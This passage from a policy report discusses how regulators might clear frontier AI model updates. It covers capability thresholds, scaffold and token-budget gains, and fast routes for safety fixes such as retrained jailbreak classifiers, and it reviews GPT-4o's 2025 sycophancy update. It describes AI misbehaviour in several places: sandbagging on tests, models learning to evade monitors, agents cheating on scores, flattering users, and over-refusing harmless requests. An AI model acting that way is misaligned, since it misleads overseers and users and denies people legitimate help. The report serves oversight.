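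Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can respond to sandbagging by finding a way of testing that overcomes it, or by using a conservative upper estimate of what the model would score without sandbagging. The second option is practical only if the alert level is far above the model's measured score.

### Which domains leave room for routine clearance

Astra's position differs between domains and between two thresholds in the same domain. The criteria in the last column are suggestions, not OpenAI's rules.

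| Domain and threshold | Astra's position | Plausible criterion for its next routine update |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, Critical | Meets the threshold | Safeguards |
| Biology and chemistry, High (helping novices make known weapons) | OpenAI treats it as past the threshold | Safeguards |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical (such as helping experts create new ones) | Below the indicative threshold on all four current tests | Capability tests with a margin |
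| AI self-improvement, High | Below, by an uncertain distance | Capability tests, with an early expert study |

The case for routine clearance is strongest for the Critical biology threshold. On the protein-function test, OpenAI's indicative threshold is 0.60. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.30 and Astra 0.40, so another gain of the same size would put the next model at 0.50, still well short. On a test of predicting which altered viral shells assemble properly, scores are closer to the threshold of 0.600 but barely changed, from 0.529 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.528 for Astra.

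These margins are meaningful only if the thresholds are sound. OpenAI calls its thresholds preliminary and based three of the four partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests are also indirect, and one of them concerns viruses that infect bacteria. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported gains on other tests, including the first answer it had seen earn full credit on a test of evading biosecurity screening. Its reviewers were unsure whether the method in that answer would work in practice.

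A developer can also let more updates pass by raising the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on Anthropic's May 2026 system card, thezvi objects that Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover any model that could significantly help an attacker. It now covers only models that could stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists, which he considers strictly harder to reach. An envelope should therefore fix the version of the threshold as well as the alert level.

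For AI self-improvement, Astra fixed about 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. That was below the indicative threshold for High, but with so few bugs the true rate could be from about 63% to 88%. Anthropic announced in November that it had met its own threshold for automated research, judged across the company, which is another reason to expect little room below the threshold here.

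The evidence can be mixed even when a model is above a threshold. In OpenAI's own trials, Astra built working attacks on a browser and an operating system. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, a decision it could not have made from any single score.

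Anthropic's system cards also rely on assessments of earlier models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, and the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 makes a similar comparison. If a model's safeguards are as strong as the earlier model's, such a comparison can clear it on capability but not on other risks. For example, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the model does not advance Anthropic's frontier but poses more alignment risk than earlier Sonnet models, though still very little.

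The comparison leaves less room for routine updates in cyberattack capability. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Both met or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal tests, so even an update numbered 5.1 could raise the highest capability level among the company's released models.

### When safeguards become the criterion

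If a model is already past a threshold, a capability test will flag every update, even one that changes almost nothing. It is then useful to compare the old safeguards with the new ones instead. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI already chooses how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach, and it can reuse safeguards from one release to the next. An envelope could use those levels as acceptance criteria.

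Astra's results show what acceptance criteria might cover. On severe biological requests, Astra scored 0.998 for responding safely, compared with 0.943 for Sol. Its score for not refusing harmless biology questions fell from 0.989 to 0.978, within the two points the specimen envelope allows. Both scores measure the model alone, so an envelope would also need to include tests of the classifiers and other protections around the model.

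An average success rate overstates the protection a safeguard provides, because an attacker can keep trying. If a safeguard failed once in 500 independent attempts, an attacker who made 1,000 would have an 86% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI therefore also reports a stricter measure, under which the model succeeds only if it resists every attack in a series. The automated attackers adapt to the model's answers, and OpenAI did not use them in training. Keeping them out of training is important for updates, because a developer could otherwise train the model on the acceptance test.

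An update can also weaken a safeguard that the developer has not touched. OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that in 93% of samples, Astra obeyed instructions restricting what it wrote in its reasoning, up from 48% for Sol. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors. But a monitor that worked on the old model may work less well on the new one, so the developer has to test the monitor with the new model.

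Capability tests remain useful after a model crosses a threshold, because safeguards that are adequate for that model may be inadequate for a much stronger one. The developer needs a higher level that would trigger a new full assessment. The European code requires at least one risk tier that the model has not reached. In OpenAI's May 2026 framework, the top tier for cyberattack has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold that Astra meets. Unless OpenAI has since added another tier, it has no higher level for the next update to reach.

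## Capability gains without any change to the weights

A dangerous-capability score applies to a model in one setup, with particular software around it, particular tools and a limit on how long it can work. The same weights may score much higher in a better setup. An envelope that covered only changes to the weights, or only training compute, would allow that gain to go untested.

Several changes can make a model more capable without altering its weights. A scaffold can store the model's earlier work and feed results back to it, so that the model can complete a long task in steps. Tools let the model look up a fact or run a program instead of guessing. Repeated attempts help when the model succeeds only occasionally, if someone can recognize the right answer. Longer reasoning gives the model room to plan and to correct its mistakes.

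### Measuring a scaffold in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such improvements on a common scale. They asked how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the enhancement. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and an ordinary model would need compute C′ to match it. Then

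compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One of their examples uses HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. Researchers had put GPT-3.5 in a scaffold called LATS, which explores several approaches to a problem, tests the code and uses the results to decide which approach to pursue. With LATS, GPT-3.5 outscored GPT-4 prompted with a few solved examples. Davidson and colleagues estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5. GPT-4, with compute 10C, scored lower than GPT-3.5 with LATS, so C′ must be more than 10C and the gain more than 10.

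LATS required no training, so a regulator who counted training compute would have found no change. A company that added LATS to someone else's model would have used 0% of the original training compute, compared with the one-third threshold in the European guidelines. However, LATS used about 80 times as much compute on each problem, which is a serious expense for a company with millions of users but perhaps a trivial one for somebody who needs a single working program.

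The figure applies to one benchmark. Another enhancement, Toolformer, gave a model tools including a calculator, a search engine and a translator. Its gain was more than 20 on some mathematics and factual questions, but it did not significantly improve translation. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and do not have high confidence in any single estimate.

### One model, two scores

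A more recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. On a single day in September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The harnesses differed mainly in how much the model could remember.

When GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in July, OpenAI found a problem with the official harness. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, which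 replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra's results under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

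| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

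The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the difference is 36 points. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter harness was also cheaper to run at every setting, so a cap on inference compute would not have prevented the gain.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms. OpenAI says that its own settings match those in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. An envelope should use tests run with the developer's own settings, because they are closer to what users get.

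The developer also has to test the old and new versions in the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large improvement, but the other 37 points came from the change of harness, not the new weights.

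### Cyberattack and token budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also found large gains in hacking. Like METR, it estimates time horizons, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raises the horizon of the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. AISI had previously found that new models doubled the horizon every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. At that rate, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months of new releases.

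One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a developer that capped its tests at 10 million tokens would have recorded a failure every time.

On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks with 2.5 million tokens and 30% with 10 million. The budget has doubled twice, so each doubling adds five points, and the model should solve about 42% with 50 million. If the envelope's alert level were 40%, raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens would take the model over it.

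More compute helps much less on some other tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with larger compute budgets, compaction and repeated chances to submit an answer. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above its usual level.

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
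|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The gains in software are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within a small budget.

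AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, while somebody following a doubtful laboratory procedure may have to wait for the experiment to finish. Larger compute budgets may therefore matter more for cyberattacks than for biology, though none of these tests measures how much models help with biological weapons.

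Newer models also tend to gain more from a larger budget, so a budget that was large enough to test the last version may be too small for the next. A developer that kept the same budget for consistency would increasingly underestimate its models' capabilities.

### What more money bought in mathematics

Epoch AI, a research organization, ran Astra on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had to write each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Astra solved two problems when it had one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Further attempts with larger budgets and different agent setups brought the total to five.

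The three extra solutions cost between $363 and $1,384 per successful attempt, so the $300 limit would have prevented all of them. Repeated attempts also mattered, since Astra solved one of the three problems in two of four attempts and each of the others in one of three.

Epoch spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, about 11 times the roughly $20,000 it spent on the official run, and got two and a half times as many solutions. Most of the unsolved problems had two to five attempts each. Epoch warns that the five solutions are not a benchmark score. It varied the setup as well as the budget, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

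Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the problems as solved by October 29, many of them in a batch of proofs that OpenAI released that month. Those proofs came from outside Epoch's test, so they don't show what Astra could do with a larger budget.

A new tool can add more capability than many repeated attempts. In Epoch AI's earlier analysis of FrontierMath, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. ChatGPT Agent, the only model in the comparison with web search, solved 14 problems that no other model did. Epoch thinks the search tool probably explains this.

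### Scaffolds that the developer did not write

A developer can ask for permission to add a tool to its own product. Its customers can add one without asking anyone.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a capability gain without any change to the weights. Strands, which publishes software for building agents, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in a harness with a command line and a searchable log of past moves, and the model wrote 734 scripts across 25 games. Strands compares its 99.95% with the official score of 30.16%, but the higher score is the company's own claim and appears to come from the public games, whereas the official score comes from a set that ARC Prize keeps partly private. Even if the true gain is smaller, it came without a model update that Anthropic could have submitted to a regulator. Anyone can reuse the harness because Strands published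 the code.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can limit tokens, withdraw a tool it hosts and close an account. But a customer can still divide a long task among many requests and run other tools on its own computer. If the developer has published the weights, it has none of these controls.

The original assessment therefore has to allow for what other people will build. Under the European code, developers should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software around a model and the computing power available to it. The code's examples of monitoring after release include watching software repositories and public forums. If someone publishes a scaffold that greatly improves a model, the developer should repeat its dangerous-capability tests with that scaffold, much as it would retest its safeguards after learning of a new jailbreak.

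### Testing high, setting limits and retesting

A developer could test each update with the largest budget and the widest set of tools that it expects anyone to use. This is affordable for short hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token limit at about $10, and the highest at less than $60. At the average cost, running 100 tasks five times each on both the old and new versions would cost about $10,000. Longer tasks are much more expensive. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens to do an hour of skilled human work, and billions to do a week's.

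It is hard to decide when to stop raising the token budget. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on AISI's short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Irregular, which worked with AISI on the cost figures, suggests looking at the cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls as the budget grows, then rises as the model uses more tokens on attempts that won't succeed. Testing at the budget where this cost is lowest is efficient, but an attacker who needs only one success may be willing to spend more. A large budget also won't reveal what the model could do in a better harness, as Astra's results in the Standard harness show.

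Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer for improvements that testers have not found, much like the safety margin in the European code. This would add expense and inconvenience because it would restrict some harmless models. Nobody knows how large the buffer should be.

Another option is to write limits into the envelope. A regulator might clear a model for tasks of up to 10 million tokens, with web search but no command line. The developer could then test that setup thoroughly, but it would need a new assessment whenever it wanted to add a tool. These limits work best in the developer's own products, where it controls the whole setup. They should also cover memory and compaction, because a token limit alone would have allowed Astra's better harness.

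Retesting on a fixed schedule has the most predictable cost, because the number of rounds does not depend on how many updates the developer ships. Each round could use the best scaffolds outsiders had published since the last one. However, if rounds were six months apart, a scaffold published the day after a round would go untested for nearly six months. OpenAI tripled Sol's score with two settings that its customers can also use, so a fixed schedule needs an exception for discoveries like that.

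### Pinning the weights and limiting edits to the scaffold

The remaining option is to keep the weights fixed and approve a set of edits to the scaffold in advance. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) proposes this for AI agents that help banks make credit decisions. The agents could adapt their instructions, their use of tools and the way they combine standard checks, but not the model. Akhtyamov argues that a bank could describe the permitted edits and the test for accepting them in its AI Act documentation, so that the edits would count as predetermined changes.

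In one simulation, a system screened customers and decided whether to flag or clear them. After the rules changed, the system flagged too many people, and a program proposed edits to fix it. Each edit was tested on past cases relabeled under the new rules. It had to significantly reduce the type of error that had prompted it, and it could make wrong no more than 0.5% of the decisions that the current version got right. The system logged each proposal before using it.

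The tests accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none of the 144 increased errors on past cases that Akhtyamov had held back. He also tried a weaker check, which passed any edit that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. It accepted 550 edits, of which 309 were harmful. Analysts in the simulation reviewed every flagged customer but only 5% of those cleared, so an edit could appear to help just by flagging fewer people. The full tests rejected one edit that would have removed 287 false alarms but made 864 of 6,696 correct decisions wrong.

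The method depends on people writing the new rule correctly and applying it to the old cases. When Akhtyamov left the old labels in place, the tests rejected every proposed edit, including all 470 proposals of the exact repair. Even with the right labels, the 0.5% limit blocked the correct repair in half of the runs with the largest structural change. Raising the limit to 1% fixed all of those runs and let no harmful edits through.

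This is early evidence. The simulation contained no language model, and the program chose edits from a fixed list that included the right answer. The cases held back for checking closely resembled those used in the tests, so finding no harmful edits among them is weaker evidence than it seems. A bank that rents its model also cannot stop the supplier from changing the weights, and Akhtyamov acknowledges that his design does not solve this problem.

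A bank can say which customers the system should flag, but a general-purpose model has no comparable set of right answers. Its developer could still use the fixed list of permitted edits and the log. The list might allow rewording a tool's description or correcting a search filter, but not adding new tools, longer memory or extra attempts. The developer would also have to run its dangerous-capability tests on the complete setup after each edit that could affect the results, however small.

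## Should safety fixes get a faster route?

Fixes that only restrict a system, such as an extra filter, should get a faster route, and so should a return to a version the developer has already assessed. Fixes that retrain the model should usually wait for ordinary testing, because the developer can often contain the fault with a restriction in the meantime.

The argument for speed is that a known weakness keeps doing harm until the developer releases a fix. Suppose 50 people a day use a jailbreak to get working malware, and a new classifier would stop 90% of them. If the developer releases the classifier after one day, about 185 people succeed over four weeks. If it spends the four weeks on tests first, 1,400 succeed. Four weeks is roughly the 20 business days described as appropriate for most evaluations in the European code.

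Slow review also gives developers a reason not to look for weaknesses, because a developer that finds one has to pay for another assessment or hold the fix until its next big release.

The objection to a faster route is that developers themselves decide which updates to call safety fixes. The Future Society wants policy to encourage safety updates, but warns in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* that an update could sneak in a large capability gain without proper review. Even an honest developer's fix can reduce one risk and accidentally increase another. A filter that blocks attack code also blocks people trying to defend against it, and training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated tasks.

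A change envelope already gives developers a fast route for fixing faults they foresee. Faults that nobody wrote into a plan are harder cases.

### Six kinds of fix

The ratings below are judgments, and they assume that the model runs on the developer's own servers.

| Fix | Speed | Reversibility | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an assessed version | Fast, if the old version is ready to run | Easy | Old faults come back; customers lose improvements they rely on |
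| Tighter access | Fastest | Easy | Legitimate users lose some or all of the service |
| New or retrained classifier | About a day at best | Easy | More blocked harmless requests; a retrained classifier may also pass requests that the old one blocked |
| System prompt edit | Fast | Easy | Can affect every conversation, and may fix little |
| Refusal training | Days, plus testing | Easy, but the flaw returns | More refusals of harmless requests; losses in other skills |
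| Removal of knowledge | Slowest | Easy, but the knowledge returns | Loss of related knowledge that people use legitimately |

Returning to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, is the only one of these fixes whose result the developer has already assessed as a whole. That assessment may be out of date if someone has since discovered a jailbreak that works on the old version.

Restricting access is the surest way to stop misuse, but it also disrupts everyone else the most. The developer can limit the disruption by restricting only the affected feature or a small group of accounts, if it knows which ones are involved.

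Editing the prompt is quick, but it can be much weaker than training. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe an automated system that starts from one example of bad behavior, generates similar cases and fine-tunes the model on them. They also tried putting 20 examples in the model's prompt instead. In tests of sycophancy, meaning telling users what they want to hear, the prompted model failed on 35% of unfamiliar cases and the fine-tuned model on 5.3%. The prompted model was also slightly more likely to resist users who were right.

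Removing dangerous knowledge from a model keeps the model from revealing it, but can also make the model less useful for legitimate research, since much of what would help someone build a biological weapon also helps a vaccine researcher. The fix is poorly suited to an emergency because the developer has to use careful elicitation to show that the knowledge is gone and not just suppressed.

### Retraining a classifier in a day

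*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers plan to repair their safeguards quickly, since nobody had built one that could resist every attack. The researchers tested the idea on six families of jailbreak and three models, each protected by a classifier that screened the user's request. The classifier's developer saw as few as one successful attack from each family. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations per family, and the researchers retrained the classifier on these and on harmless requests.

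Retraining cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold for new attacks from the same families and more than 15-fold for modified versions that the classifier had not seen. Much of the reduction came from the variations used in retraining. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time on average without the variations, compared with 1.3% when the researchers used all of them.

Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the researchers had set the classifier's threshold to keep refusals at their original level. They also trained and tested it on harmless requests from the same collection, so the result probably overstates how well the method works. They assumed, too, that the developer could recognize a successful attack afterwards. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid repair may be inadequate on its own where a single answer can cause substantial harm, because the repair comes only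 after an attack has succeeded.

A commercial system has since used a similar method on live traffic. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a filter sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company that employs two of them. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting examples. Software then generates about 4,000 training examples, checks them, retrains the filter and tests the result. The whole process takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 by hand. Between April and June 2026, it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The other, an attack in a language with little training data, went to staff after two failed attempts.

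These are the company's own figures, but its release rule is a useful model for an envelope. The rule uses F1, a score out of 100 that falls when the filter misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. A new version goes live if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the software generates fresh data. Anything in between gets another round of training.

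The five-point limit applies only to the change from the previous version, so small losses could add up unless Sangfor also compared new versions with the original, as FDA recommends for devices. In the published results, the losses barely added up, with the score on the first threat falling only from 96.65 to 96.24 over five later updates.

Attackers could also try to exploit the automation by feeding misleading examples into the training data, so Sangfor still requires a person to confirm each threat.

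Quick retraining helps only if somebody notices the problem. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that learns from unusual-looking requests. The filter needed a median of two update steps to stop every test attack of a new kind. But when Ming and colleagues tried it on six threats, its detector never flagged two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, so the filter never learned to block them.

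Classifiers have also become less disruptive for ordinary users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early system, which Anthropic had already revised to reduce false alarms, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and increased computing use by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. In 1,700 hours, testers found no single technique that drew out answers to all eight dangerous test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

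The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which the classifier runs on live traffic without blocking anything. A fast route could require a shadow deployment first. At that rate, a classifier would flag about 50 of 100,000 conversations, few enough for staff to read them all before they let it block anything.

### What refusal training costs

Refusal training can make a model reject harmless requests that merely look dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The wording of the training examples affects how often this happens. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that models trained on the reasons for declining complied with such harmless requests more often than models trained on explicit refusals.

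The choice of grader also affects the result. The paper's grader for harmless requests scored 0.81 for agreement with human judges, where 1 is perfect agreement. Its grader for harmful requests scored only 0.48 on the same task. An envelope should therefore name the grader as well as the limit on extra refusals.

A training recipe that is safe for one model can make another much less capable. When A3 applied settings chosen for a Qwen model to a Llama model of similar size, the Llama model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided such a drop by devoting 85% of the training to ordinary examples, but then the rate of sycophantic answers fell by little more than two percentage points. So a regulator can't approve a recipe once and let developers use it on any model.

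Training against a monitor can also teach a model to hide what the monitor looks for, so a clean result from that monitor is weak evidence that the fix worked.

### Automated fixes for ten alignment failures

Developers may soon be able to produce fixes much faster than they can assess them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic released in August, describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to repair ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and privacy violations. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on several safety benchmarks. The agent could repeat this cycle for up to 48 hours in total.

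The agents saw their scores but not the test questions. The scoring program rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, school mathematics or ability to follow instructions. For all ten faults, the top method improved results on another benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The repairs closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after much more training.

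Anthropic wrote in its summary that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities." In the paper's appendix, however, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. None of these falls was statistically significant, because the test had only 200 prompts and would generally miss any loss smaller than 11 to 13 points. But if the fixes had no real effect and the tests were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about 1 in 1,000. The chance is higher here because several of the models were the same before training, but the pattern still suggests a real loss.

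One agent's write-up suggests a possible explanation: training a model to ignore text added to a question may also make it ignore legitimate additions, such as a request to answer in three sentences. A developer might train a model this way to stop it from repeating false claims planted in a prompt.

In larger trials, the agents' most common side effect was over-refusal, meaning that models refused too many harmless requests. Chen and colleagues ran two week-long searches for methods that improved ten kinds of safety at once, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. On the smaller model, the scoring program rejected 73 of 340 attempts, 69 of them at least partly for over-refusal. On the larger model, 84 of 90 rejections were at least partly for over-refusal. A developer that looked only at safety would have preferred a rejected attempt on the smaller model, with a combined safety score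 of 48.0, to the best attempt that passed, which scored 21.6.

A narrow test can also make a fix look better than it is. When the agents worked against one benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads), their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2% on one related benchmark and made the model worse by 12% on another. One method for reducing deception slightly improved the benchmark scores, but the model behaved more deceptively than the original in simulated conversations. A developer should therefore test an urgent fix on related faults as well as the one that prompted it.

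The agents' faults were also unusually easy to measure. A newly discovered fault may have no benchmark, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. The study also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. A fast route should limit how often a developer can retake a test.

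### Two possible rules

One rule would let a developer release any safety fix at once and report it within days. The developer would name the fault, show evidence of it, and include only the fix in the release. It would run its automated capability tests before release and send the regulator the remaining results within, say, five business days. If it missed the deadline, it would have to withdraw the fix and contain the fault some other way.

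This rule is fast, but it relies on the developer to label the change correctly when a mistake can do the most damage. A report five days later can't undo the harm a badly retrained model has caused. Developers would also be tempted to label ordinary post-training as a safety fix, particularly when a competitor was about to release something.

The other rule would automatically approve only changes that restrict the system. A change would qualify if the system still blocked everything it blocked before and gained no new ability. Lower usage limits, closed accounts and extra filters would usually pass, and a regulator could check most of them from the design without waiting for test results.

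Refusal training would not qualify, whatever its purpose, because nobody can tell from its design what else it will change. A system prompt edit would not qualify either, even if it only added a prohibition, because the model interprets the new sentence alongside all the others.

A retrained classifier is less straightforward. Sangfor's original filter wrongly blocked 67% of harmless requests in its role-play test. The retrained version blocked 1.7%, while catching almost the same share of harmful ones. The retraining was a good repair, but it mostly made the filter more permissive, so it should not get automatic clearance. A developer in a hurry could instead run the old and new classifiers together and block whatever either one flags. If they flagged 0.38% and 0.05% of conversations separately, together they would flag at most 0.43%. The developer could retire the old classifier once the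 new one passes ordinary testing.

Restrictions can still hurt people. A filter for questions about poisons might block a parent whose child has swallowed bleach, and a model that loses its search tool may guess at facts it used to look up. A company could also use "safety" as an excuse to cut off a competitor. Automatic clearance should therefore expire after perhaps 30 days unless the developer shows how many legitimate requests the restriction blocked and why it is still needed.

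The restriction rule is the better default. If an extra classifier can contain a jailbreak within a day, there is little reason to rush out a retrained model. The developer can test the retrained model while the classifier protects users, then remove the classifier if it is no longer needed. Returning to an assessed version should also get automatic clearance, unless the developer has since found that version unsafe. Such a return is especially useful for faults such as sycophancy, which can affect any conversation and are hard to block with a filter.

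The developer should release first only if neither a restriction nor an older version would contain the harm. Even then, it should start with a small share of users if the fault allows it. The European code's allowance for immaterial updates is just as quick, but it covers both fixes and ordinary updates.

A faster route for safety fixes does not work well for models with published weights, because the developer cannot recall the old copies. The people most likely to misuse a flaw have the least reason to switch to a corrected version, and they can remove a filter that runs on their own computers. A fast route may help honest users get a fix sooner, but it does not justify a weaker assessment before the developer publishes the weights.

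## What the GPT-4o and Grok failures of 2025 show

Change envelopes have no track record with frontier models, but three faulty updates from 2025 show what an envelope would have to catch. One made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic in April. The other two affected Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on his social network X. Both companies later explained what went wrong, OpenAI in much more detail, but outsiders cannot verify most of either account.

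### GPT-4o and the missing test

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), such an update often combines many small post-training changes that the company has tested separately. Because these updates are so regular, they are natural candidates for an envelope.

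OpenAI updated GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. In reinforcement learning, it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings can reward flattery.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, although each change had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 10 points above a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the balance 6 points toward flattery. Either change alone leaves the frank answer 4 points ahead, but both together put the flattering answer 2 points ahead.

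The updated model did more than flatter. OpenAI says that it also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The GPT-4o update had passed OpenAI's checks. Its scores on fixed sets of test questions generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. The release process included no test for sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec discourages it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

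Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good results, and released the update.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because one of its measures was the same kind of thumbs-up rating that OpenAI had just used in training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on that measure. OpenAI later avoided this problem in its jailbreak tests of Astra by not using the automated attackers in training.

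OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, then began rolling back to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update prominently because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle.

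OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavior problems block a launch, even if the only evidence was its testers' judgment. It also promised to announce subtle updates along with their known limitations, and to let volunteers try some updates early.

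### Did OpenAI's changes hold?

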